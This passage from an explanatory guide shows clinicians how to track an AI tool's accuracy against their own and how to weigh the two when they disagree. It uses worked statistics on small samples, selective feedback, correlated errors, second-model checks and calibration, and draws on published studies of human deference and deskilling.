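A radiologist who reads 20 such scans a day could collect 1,000 in ten working weeks. A specialist who sees two relevant cases a week would need almost ten years, and by then the software would have changed many times. Colleagues can pool their cases to measure the AI, but each still has to measure their own accuracy. Small samples are more useful when the difference is large. If the AI had won 25 of the 26 disagreements, the interval would run from 81% to 99%, and the expert could act on that straight away.

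Even if the AI has made no mistakes so far, its true error rate may not be zero. If that rate is e, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 20, it could be as high as 15%, and an AI with the published error rate of 10% would make no mistakes in 20 cases about one time in eight.

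In this rule, n must be the number of cases in which the error was possible. If the AI has missed no bleeds in 100 scans, but only 20 showed a bleed, then n is 20 and the AI could still be missing up to 15% of bleeds.

### When only some outcomes are known

These calculations assume that the user eventually learns the truth about every case, or at least a random sample of them. In practice, the decision often determines whether anyone finds out. A judge who detains a defendant despite a low risk score never learns whether that person would have reoffended.

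Suppose the hospital orders a second scan only when the radiologist reports a bleed, and the radiologist always sticks to the first judgement. In 100 scans, the invented expert reports 28 bleeds, of which 14 are real. If the AI's errors are independent of the expert's, it will be right on about 26 of those 28. In the record, the AI's accuracy is therefore 93% and the expert's is 50%, although the true figures are 90% and 80%. The record omits all six bleeds the expert missed and seven of the AI's eight false alarms.

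The disagreements in the record are even more misleading:

| | Cases | AI right | Expert right | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert sees a bleed | 14 | 13 | 1 | Yes |
| Only the AI sees a bleed | 12 | 5 | 7 | No |

On this evidence, the AI is right in 93% of disagreements. But when the AI flags a scan on which the radiologist sees nothing (the second row), it is right only 42% of the time.

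The remedy is to check some cases that would otherwise go unchecked. A second reader could look at all 12 scans that only the AI flagged, plus a random tenth of the 60 that both cleared, which makes 18 extra readings. Each of the six randomly chosen scans then counts ten times in the accuracy calculation. Patients who come back with symptoms can't replace this sample, because they are more likely than the others to have had a bleed.

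Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the AI's advice affected what happened. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. A label, supposedly from an AI, marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

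The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
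| | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look right. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To find out that the labels were wrong, a physician had to look only at the treated patients in each group.

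That can't explain the second experiment, where the drug did nothing and both groups recovered equally often. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and roughly 13 of those recovered anyway. The physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people see many patients recover after taking the drug and conclude that it worked.

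Some deference to the labels was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. They also saw the label before forming their own view. The task was much simpler than clinical practice, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But anyone whose decisions affect outcomes should count those outcomes separately for each combination of the AI's answer and the action taken.

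### What people learn without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments suggesting that people's impressions of an AI's accuracy are very unreliable unless someone has been telling them the right answers. This is a reason to keep a written record, even though it takes effort and experienced professionals may feel they already know how good the AI is.

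Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most of the experiments was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. To establish a track record, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the model's answer.

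In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, they switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. The model's track record made no difference to how often they switched, with rates of 90%, 88% and 89% respectively.

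The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the fifth question much harder for the model to win. It was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model now had to argue for a wrong answer whatever its record. Some students had no conversation and just saw a line stating the model's answer. The students gave up their correct answer this often:

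| | Model right in the first four | Model wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, people couldn't tell a model that had always been wrong from one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad adviser. Feedback also has a risk, because 67% of the students who had correctly learned that the model was reliable then followed its advice when it was wrong.

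In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online received feedback and advice from either a newer model or another participant. Across all conversations, they agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. On the last question, participants agreed with a model that had a perfect record 90% of the time and with one that had a mixed record 55% of the time. For human advisers the difference was small, 51% against 45%. The model was already very persuasive in the first conversation, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls when people see errors, so it stays high where nobody points out the errors.

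Some participants noticed that something was wrong. In the second experiment, students whose model had always been right said it made fewer errors than the other students' models, but they were no more likely to follow it. Students who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting bad advice about it, and 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The percentages probably don't apply to a radiologist. The questions were so hard that the students got only about half of them right, nobody paid them for accuracy, and the model argued for falsehoods by design. The one-line hints are closer to a flag on a scan, and people followed those much less often. However, the pattern was the same with the hints, where the track record had a clear effect when there was feedback and none when there wasn't.

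Feedback also works less well when people rely on memory. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from human advisers of varying accuracy. Even after meeting each adviser several times, participants followed their advice more than the advisers' performance justified. The researchers traced this to optimistic initial expectations and to confirmation bias in how participants updated them. A running count of right and wrong answers avoids both problems.

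### Being told a figure and seeing it for oneself

Most users start with a published accuracy and gain their own experience later. Yin and colleagues tested which of these influences people's decisions. They told some of their 1,994 participants that the speed-dating model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and gave the others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was right in 16 of the first 20. Participants followed the model more when they had been told a higher figure. This effect shrank after they saw the model's actual score, but it didn't disappear.

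It was sensible for participants to give the stated figure some weight even after seeing the real one, because 20 cases are not many. The interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%, so three of the four stated figures were still plausible. In a second experiment, some participants saw the model get only 11 of 20 right. The interval is then 34% to 74%, which rules out a stated 90% or 95%, and the stated figure had at most a very small effect on these participants. It still affected those who saw the model get all 20 right.

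Participants also seem to have compared the model with themselves. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that participants trusted the model more when its score was higher than their own, unless the model's score was far below the stated figure. Participants could compare the two because the screen showed both scores, which hardly any products do.

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, also found an effect of stated accuracy when they compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People used all three more when the accuracy was stated, and they used the more accurate sources most. They expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. A vendor's figure can therefore considerably change how much people use a system's advice, which is a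 problem if the figure doesn't hold for their own cases.

One simple way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to treat the published figure as a number of local cases. Suppose the radiologist decides that the published 90% is worth 50 cases, or 45 right out of 50. If the AI then gets 16 of the first 20 local cases right, the combined estimate is (45 + 16)/(50 + 20), or 87%. If the AI is still right 80% of the time after 400 local cases, the estimate falls to 81% and the published figure hardly matters. The choice of 50 is a judgement, and the number should be higher if the test cases closely resemble the user's own, and much lower if the vendor tested an older version at a different kind of hospital.

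### When the user's own accuracy changes

The user's accuracy can also change, possibly because of the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas but switched it off on some days. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

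The 95% interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, which affects how many adenomas there are to find, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other changes over those months could have contributed, and an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination didn't change.

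A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal, not significantly different from the start. Among the experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. A rough interval for the difference in the experienced group runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 3, so a lasting loss of 6 points looks unlikely in this group.

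The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. A radiologist who uses the software every day could still be affected, because they, like the Polish doctors, have not stopped. AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, although the study had only six doctors.

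Because there is so little evidence on either side, *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians directly, both with and without the AI. The first judgements in the record partly do this, since the user makes them without help. But they may understate what the user can do alone, because someone who expects the AI to check every scan may look less carefully. An occasional session with the AI switched off would show the difference.

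A single user will struggle to detect a modest loss of skill. One of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 36% of 216 examinations before the AI arrived and 28% of 260 afterwards. Another found them in 14% of 91 examinations before and 28% of 47 afterwards. Either change could be due to chance. The invented expert would need almost 1,100 cases from before the AI arrived, and as many from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. A department can reach those numbers by pooling its doctors' cases, provided it starts recording before it switches the software on.

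## Calculating who is probably right when the two disagree

Once the radiologist knows the AI's accuracy and their own, a short calculation gives the probability that the AI is right when the two disagree. The simplest version assumes independent errors, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on scans the radiologist gets wrong than on other scans. Real errors are seldom fully independent, but it is easy to correct for this afterwards.

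### The odds in a disagreement

Call the AI's accuracy a and the user's h. On a yes-or-no question two different answers can't both be wrong, so in every disagreement exactly one party is right. The AI is right and the user wrong in a(1 − h) of all cases, and the user is right and the AI wrong in h(1 − a). Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that the AI is right:

odds = a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)] = [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]

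Each square bracket on the right is one party's own odds of being right. These are 9 to 1 for the invented AI and 4 to 1 for the expert, so in a disagreement the odds favour the AI by 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1. That is a probability of 69%, the same 18 out of 26 as in the earlier examples. An AI that is wrong on 10% of all cases is therefore wrong on 31% of the cases where this expert contradicts it. The error rate roughly triples because the expert also gives most of the AI's correct answers, and disagreements exclude those cases.

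The same formula gives these probabilities that the AI is right:

| User's accuracy | AI 80% | AI 90% | AI 95% | AI 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 50% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 31% | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 32% | 50% | 84% |

When the user and the AI are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement, whatever their level of accuracy. A user who is right 95% of the time should expect to be right in about two in three disagreements with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal near the top of the scale. Improving an AI from 95% to 99% accuracy cuts its errors by four-fifths and raises the share of disagreements in which it is right, against a 90% expert, from 68% to 92%.

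The right row can depend on how sure the expert feels about a given scan. If their record shows that they are right 95% of the time when they feel this sure, they should use the 95% row instead of the one for their overall accuracy, and probably keep their answer. But the AI's accuracy then has to come from the scans where the expert felt this sure, because scans that are easy for the expert are often easy for the AI too. The expert needs the record because a feeling of certainty can mislead, as it did the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

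### Which of them said yes

The 69% is an average over all disagreements, both those where only the AI flags a scan and those where only the expert does. On the invented pair's head scans, the AI was right in nearly all the disagreements where only the expert saw a bleed, but in fewer than half of those where only the AI saw one. This gap widens as the condition gets rarer.

To separate the two situations, start from the base rate and adjust it for each answer with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A flag's likelihood ratio is sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and an all-clear's is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. If the errors are independent among the ill and also among the healthy, then

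odds of the condition = base-rate odds × ratio for the AI's answer × ratio for the user's answer

Take a condition that affects 1% of patients. The AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. This time the expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The AI flags a patient whom the expert clears. The base-rate odds are 1 to 99, the flag's ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, and the all-clear's is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.019, so the probability that the patient has the condition is about 1.9%. Counting 20,000 such patients gives the same result:

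| | Ill (200) | Healthy (19,800) | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 144 | 99 | 59% |
| Only the AI flags | 36 | 1,881 | 1.9% |
| Only the expert flags | 16 | 891 | 1.8% |
| Neither flags | 4 | 16,929 | 0.02% |

The expert's overall accuracy here is just under 95%, so by the accuracy formula the AI is right in 33% of disagreements. That average is correct, but it doesn't help with any individual patient, because the AI is right 2% of the time when only the AI flags and 98% of the time when only the expert flags. At such a low base rate, nearly every lone flag is a false alarm, so whoever doesn't flag the patient is almost certainly right.

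The AI's flag is still informative. With the expert's all-clear alone, the probability would be 0.2%. The flag raises it about ninefold, to 1.9%. Whether that is enough to justify another test depends on how serious a missed case would be.

*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) gives a rule for settling disagreements when each party is as accurate on positive cases as on negative ones. The paper is mainly about a decision-maker who would like the AI to be wrong, but the rule is simplest for someone who only wants the right answer. That person should divide the more accurate party's odds of being right by the other party's odds. If the result is greater than the odds of the more common answer, they should always side with the more accurate party. Otherwise, they should give the more common answer whenever the two disagree. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%,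 the result is 9 divided by 4, or 2.25, so they should answer every disagreement with "no" when fewer than 31% of cases are positive. For example, if 20% of scans show a bleed, calling a bleed only when both see one gives 93 right answers in 100, three more than the AI alone. But it also misses 28% of the bleeds, compared with the AI's 10%, and an emergency department is unlikely to accept that for three extra correct answers.

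### When both make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated if the user and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose the AI and the expert in the invented example are both wrong in 6 cases out of 100, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. The AI still makes 10 errors and the expert 20, so the AI alone is wrong in 4 cases and the expert alone in 14. They disagree in 18 cases, and the AI is right in 14 of those, or 78%. They agree in the other 82 and are wrong in 6 of those, so the chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises from 2.7% to 7.3%.

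Both changes occur because a shared mistake never shows up as a disagreement. Each additional shared mistake means one fewer error made by the AI alone and one fewer made by the expert alone. The AI had fewer solo errors to begin with, so they fall by half, from 8 to 4, while the expert's fall only from 18 to 14. The expert is therefore wrong in a larger proportion of the remaining disagreements. The additional shared mistakes end up among the agreed answers, which nobody is checking for errors.

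Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that connects these quantities. They apply it to pairs of AI models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any two parties:

share both get wrong = (1 − a)(1 − h) + r√[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are independent. For the 90/80 pair the square root is 0.12, so if both are wrong in 6% of cases, the correlation is one third. The rate at which both are wrong can't exceed the more accurate party's error rate.

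| Both wrong (of 100) | Correlation | Disagreements | AI right in | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 26 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 22 | 73% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 18 | 78% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 10 | 100% | 11.1% |

In every row, the AI is right in exactly ten more disagreements than it is wrong, because the two error counts differ by ten. On yes-or-no questions, the more accurate party is therefore right in most disagreements, however correlated the errors are, though this is again an average over both kinds of disagreement. If the two are equally accurate, correlation doesn't affect how often each is right when they disagree, but it still makes their agreement less reassuring.

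*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts of right and wrong answers from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. These counts suggest how large the correction is. The table compares them with what we would expect from the clinicians' and the AI's accuracies if their errors were independent. The middle columns show how often the more accurate side was right when the two disagreed, and the last two show how often an agreed answer was wrong.

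| Task | More accurate side | Right in disagreements: predicted | Actual | Agreed but wrong: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI | 56% | 56% | 7% | 8% |
| Heartbeats on an ECG | AI | 62% | 68% | 23% | 29% |
| Spinal X-rays | Clinicians | 52% | 52% | 7% | 7% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | AI | 65% | 68% | 7% | 10% |
| Small-bowel lesions | AI | 55% | 57% | 6% | 13% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Clinicians | 54% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
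| Colorectal lesions | Clinicians | 55% | 58% | 10% | 17% |

The formula for disagreements is accurate to within about six percentage points, and its errors understate the probability that the more accurate side is right. Its prediction of how often agreed answers are wrong is much less accurate, and for small-bowel lesions it is half the actual rate. A user who assumes that errors are independent will therefore go wrong mainly by trusting agreement too much. In five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI, so the overlap in errors partly reflects how they built it. The other two studies, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, did not simulate the AI. Errors were close to independent for the spinal X-rays. For the colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips and the correlation was 0.36, close to the invented figure of one third.

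The most likely explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone, since those endoscopists answered before seeing the AI's answer and so couldn't have been influenced by it. Take again the mix of 80 easy and 20 hard scans, on which the AI is right 95% and 70% of the time. Suppose the expert is right on 85% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones, which keeps the expert's overall accuracy at 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 3 cases out of 100 instead of 2. The hard scans make up a fifth of the total but almost two-fifths of the disagreements. When the two disagree on a hard scan, the AI is right only 61% of the time, compared with 77% on an easy one. An expert who can tell that a scan is hard should use the accuracies for hard scans, if anyone has measured them.

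Shared blind spots are the other likely cause. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) assumes independent errors and argues that this is most plausible on easy cases, where human mistakes are few and random. It acknowledges that the assumption fails if the person and the model both struggle with the same group of patients or visual artefact.

The two opinions can be so correlated that the user's adds nothing. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves this for a person who knows nothing beyond what the AI was given. Suppose the AI extracts everything a scan can reveal and correctly puts the probability of a bleed at 90%. An expert looking only at the same scan says there isn't one. The probability is still 90%, because the AI's figure already includes any information in the expert's answer. Combining the two opinions by their error rates would wrongly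 lower it to 69%. If the expert had agreed with the AI, the probability would also have stayed at 90%. No real AI extracts everything from an image, but the example shows why it matters whether a user has seen something the AI hasn't.

Someone with a long enough record of past disagreements can count who was right and doesn't need the formula. It is for users who know both accuracies but have few disagreements to count. For them, 69% is a reasonable starting point for the invented pair, and the true figure is more likely to be above it than below.

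### More than two possible answers

A diagnosis usually has more than two candidates, so the AI and the expert can disagree and both be wrong. If their errors are independent and they never name the same wrong answer, the invented pair disagree in 28 cases out of 100. The AI is right in 18 of those (64%), the expert in 8 (29%), and neither in 2 (7%). The odds between the two are still 9 to 4, but each is somewhat less likely to be right than if there were only two possible diagnoses.

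This third possibility, that both are wrong, becomes important for hard questions. In the Boston emergency department comparison, the AI was right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%. On the same assumptions, the AI would be right in 48% of disagreements, the physician in 29%, and neither in almost a quarter. The AI's answer is still more likely to be right than the physician's, but it is more likely wrong than right, so the physician would do better to look for a third diagnosis or order another test than to choose between the two.

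Agreement is more reassuring when there are dozens of possible diagnoses, because two people who err independently will rarely choose the same wrong one. The benefit is smaller if some wrong answers are especially tempting. The best data on this come from pairs of AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. If the same were true of the invented pair, and both were wrong in 6 cases, about 4.5% of their agreed answers would be wrong. That is lower than the 7.3% for yes-or-no questions, but still far from negligible.

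### How people combine the two opinions

Few professionals do this arithmetic, so researchers have tried to work out what they do instead. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt, reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read old chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals. The AI and the radiologists each gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists sometimes saw the AI's prediction, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The reference standard was the average opinion of five specialists in chest radiology.

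The paper's latest revision, from August 2026, covers 227 radiologists. The AI, a research model first published in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The predictions had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. They improved accuracy when they confidently ruled out a condition or when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when they were uncertain or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

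To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates:

new odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (own odds)^d

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. In the invented pair, the expert is 80% sure that there is no bleed, and the AI's flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. If their errors are independent, the correct probability of a bleed is 69%. An expert using the radiologists' weights would put it at 34% and override the AI. The flag would change this expert's mind only if its likelihood ratio were at least about 109, which would take an AI that is right more than 99% of the time.

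Underweighting alone can't explain why advice sometimes made the radiologists less accurate, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Their second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%, that prediction on its own is evidence of disease, because it is above the base rate. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow and thinks disease likely should lower their estimate on seeing the 30%, since the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

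This neglect of correlation is an inference from a statistical model; nobody observed the radiologists' reasoning. The version of the model that includes this neglect fitted the data much better than the two versions without it, and only that version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. The radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out how much harm correlation neglect does in theory. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate a number from a set of clues, and some clues are in both sets. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared clues twice, once in their own estimate and again in the AI's.

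If the overlap is below one half, the advice always helps, because the new information outweighs the double counting. Above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the person do worse than they would alone. Suppose the overlap is 70% and the person's own clues contain as much information as the background knowledge everybody starts with. The advice then helps only if the AI's clues contain at least 80% as much information as the person's. If they contain more than about 106% as much, the AI alone does better than the person does with its help. The combination beats both of them only between these two values, and if the overlap exceeds 75%, no such range exists. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse by seeing the advice.

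These thresholds probably overstate the danger for people like the radiologists. The model assumes that people give the AI full weight and never learn, but the radiologists gave it about a quarter of its proper weight and so double-counted less. The model also predicts that the overlap stays about the same when a better AI draws on the same sources, which is useful to a department choosing software. A new version that reads the same X-rays more accurately will still share most of its evidence with the radiologist, but one that also has access to the patient's earlier scans might not.

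The effect of overlap is greatest when both parties agree on something rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and an AI who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI is only repeating what the doctor saw, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag. A doctor who ignores this correlation would start treatment on one weak piece of evidence.

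### What a second AI model adds

An expert who disagrees with an AI can ask a second one. Suppose the second model is also right in 90 cases out of 100, and the expert's errors are independent of both models' errors. The expert asks the second model about the 26 disagreements with the first and accepts whichever answer two of the three gave.

| Errors the two models share (of 10) | If it backs the first AI, the AI is right | If it backs the expert, the expert is right | Correct answers in the 26 disagreements |
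|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 95% | 80% | 23 |
| 4 | 84% | 80% | 22 |
| 10 (a copy) | 69% | Never happens | 18 |

The more errors two models share, the less evidence the second adds by agreeing with the first, and a copy adds none. Disagreement between them remains just as informative. If the models are equally accurate, their conflicting answers cancel out, leaving the expert's own odds of 4 to 1. A correlated second model is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first, though it does so less often than an independent model would.

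Disagreements are fairly common even among good models. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that the strongest models in their comparison disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions on two difficult benchmarks. A second model therefore adds some information, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's. Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they come from the same company or have the same architecture, and that more accurate models also share more errors, even when their companies and architectures differ. A user who picks the two best models available may therefore get two whose errors overlap unusually often.

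Larger panels suffer from the same problem. A common measure is the effective number of votes,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of models and r the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict less than one. The correlation can be higher still. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a figure of 0.96 for three leading models asked to predict share prices, so that the three amounted to 1.03 voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time; independent errors would have made it 64.9%.

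If advisers' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin of the vote. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed. A unanimous panel would almost certainly be right. When errors are correlated, unanimous mistakes become much more common, and they look the same to the user as unanimous correct answers.

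Polling many models can be less accurate than asking the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. These shared errors only partly explain the gap, because a simple majority also gives the weakest model the same vote as the strongest.

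Choosing a second model from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model often helps more than choosing a less correlated one. By their formula, two models that are each 90% accurate, with a correlation of 0.36, are both wrong in 4.2% of cases. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 3.3%, while replacing one model with a 95% accurate one at the original correlation lowers it to 2.9%.

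Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The user separately asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both must have accepted the false one. A radiologist could similarly ask whether a scan shows a bleed and, separately, whether it is free of one. The test misses every case where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the pair of models and the dataset.

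## Using the confidence the AI states for a single case

A 10% error rate is an average over all of the AI's answers, and some are more likely to be correct than others. If the AI gives a well-calibrated confidence for each scan, the radiologist can work out which disagreements the AI is likely to be wrong about.

Suppose the invented AI states 95% confidence on 80 of 100 scans and 70% on the other 20, and is right exactly that often. It gets 76 + 14 = 90 right, as before. The expert is right 80% of the time in both groups. The disagreement formula, applied to each group separately, gives these results:

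| AI's confidence | Scans | Disagreements | AI right in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 83% |
| 70% | 20 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 37% |
| All | 100 | 26 | 18 | 69% |

An expert who accepts the AI's answer when it states 95% confidence and keeps their own when it states 70% gets 76 + 16 = 92 answers right, two more than by always accepting the AI's answer.

On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the AI is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever its confidence is higher than the expert's accuracy on the same scans. If the 20 low-confidence scans are also hard for the expert, who gets only 60% of them right, the AI is right in 61% of the disagreements. The advice then reverses, and the expert should accept the AI's answer even at 70% confidence, because overriding it would give 12 right answers on those scans instead of 14. Low confidence is therefore a reason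 to override the AI only if the expert is more accurate than the AI on such cases. To check this, the radiologist can add the AI's confidence to each line of the record and count their own right answers where it was low.

### How to check the stated confidence

To check calibration, a tester sorts the AI's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60–70%, and works out the share of right answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

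expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between each confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (confidence − result)²

Lower is better on both measures. Four versions of the invented AI, all with the same 90 right answers, would score as follows:

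| Confidence the AI states | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on 80 scans, 70% on 20 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 90% on every scan | 0 | 0.090 |
| 99% on 80 scans, 90% on 20 | 0.072 | 0.089 |
| 99% on every scan | 0.090 | 0.098 |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an AI has no calibration error if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every case, even though its right and wrong answers then get the same confidence. The Brier score does account for this, because it rewards a system for giving higher confidence to the answers that turn out right.

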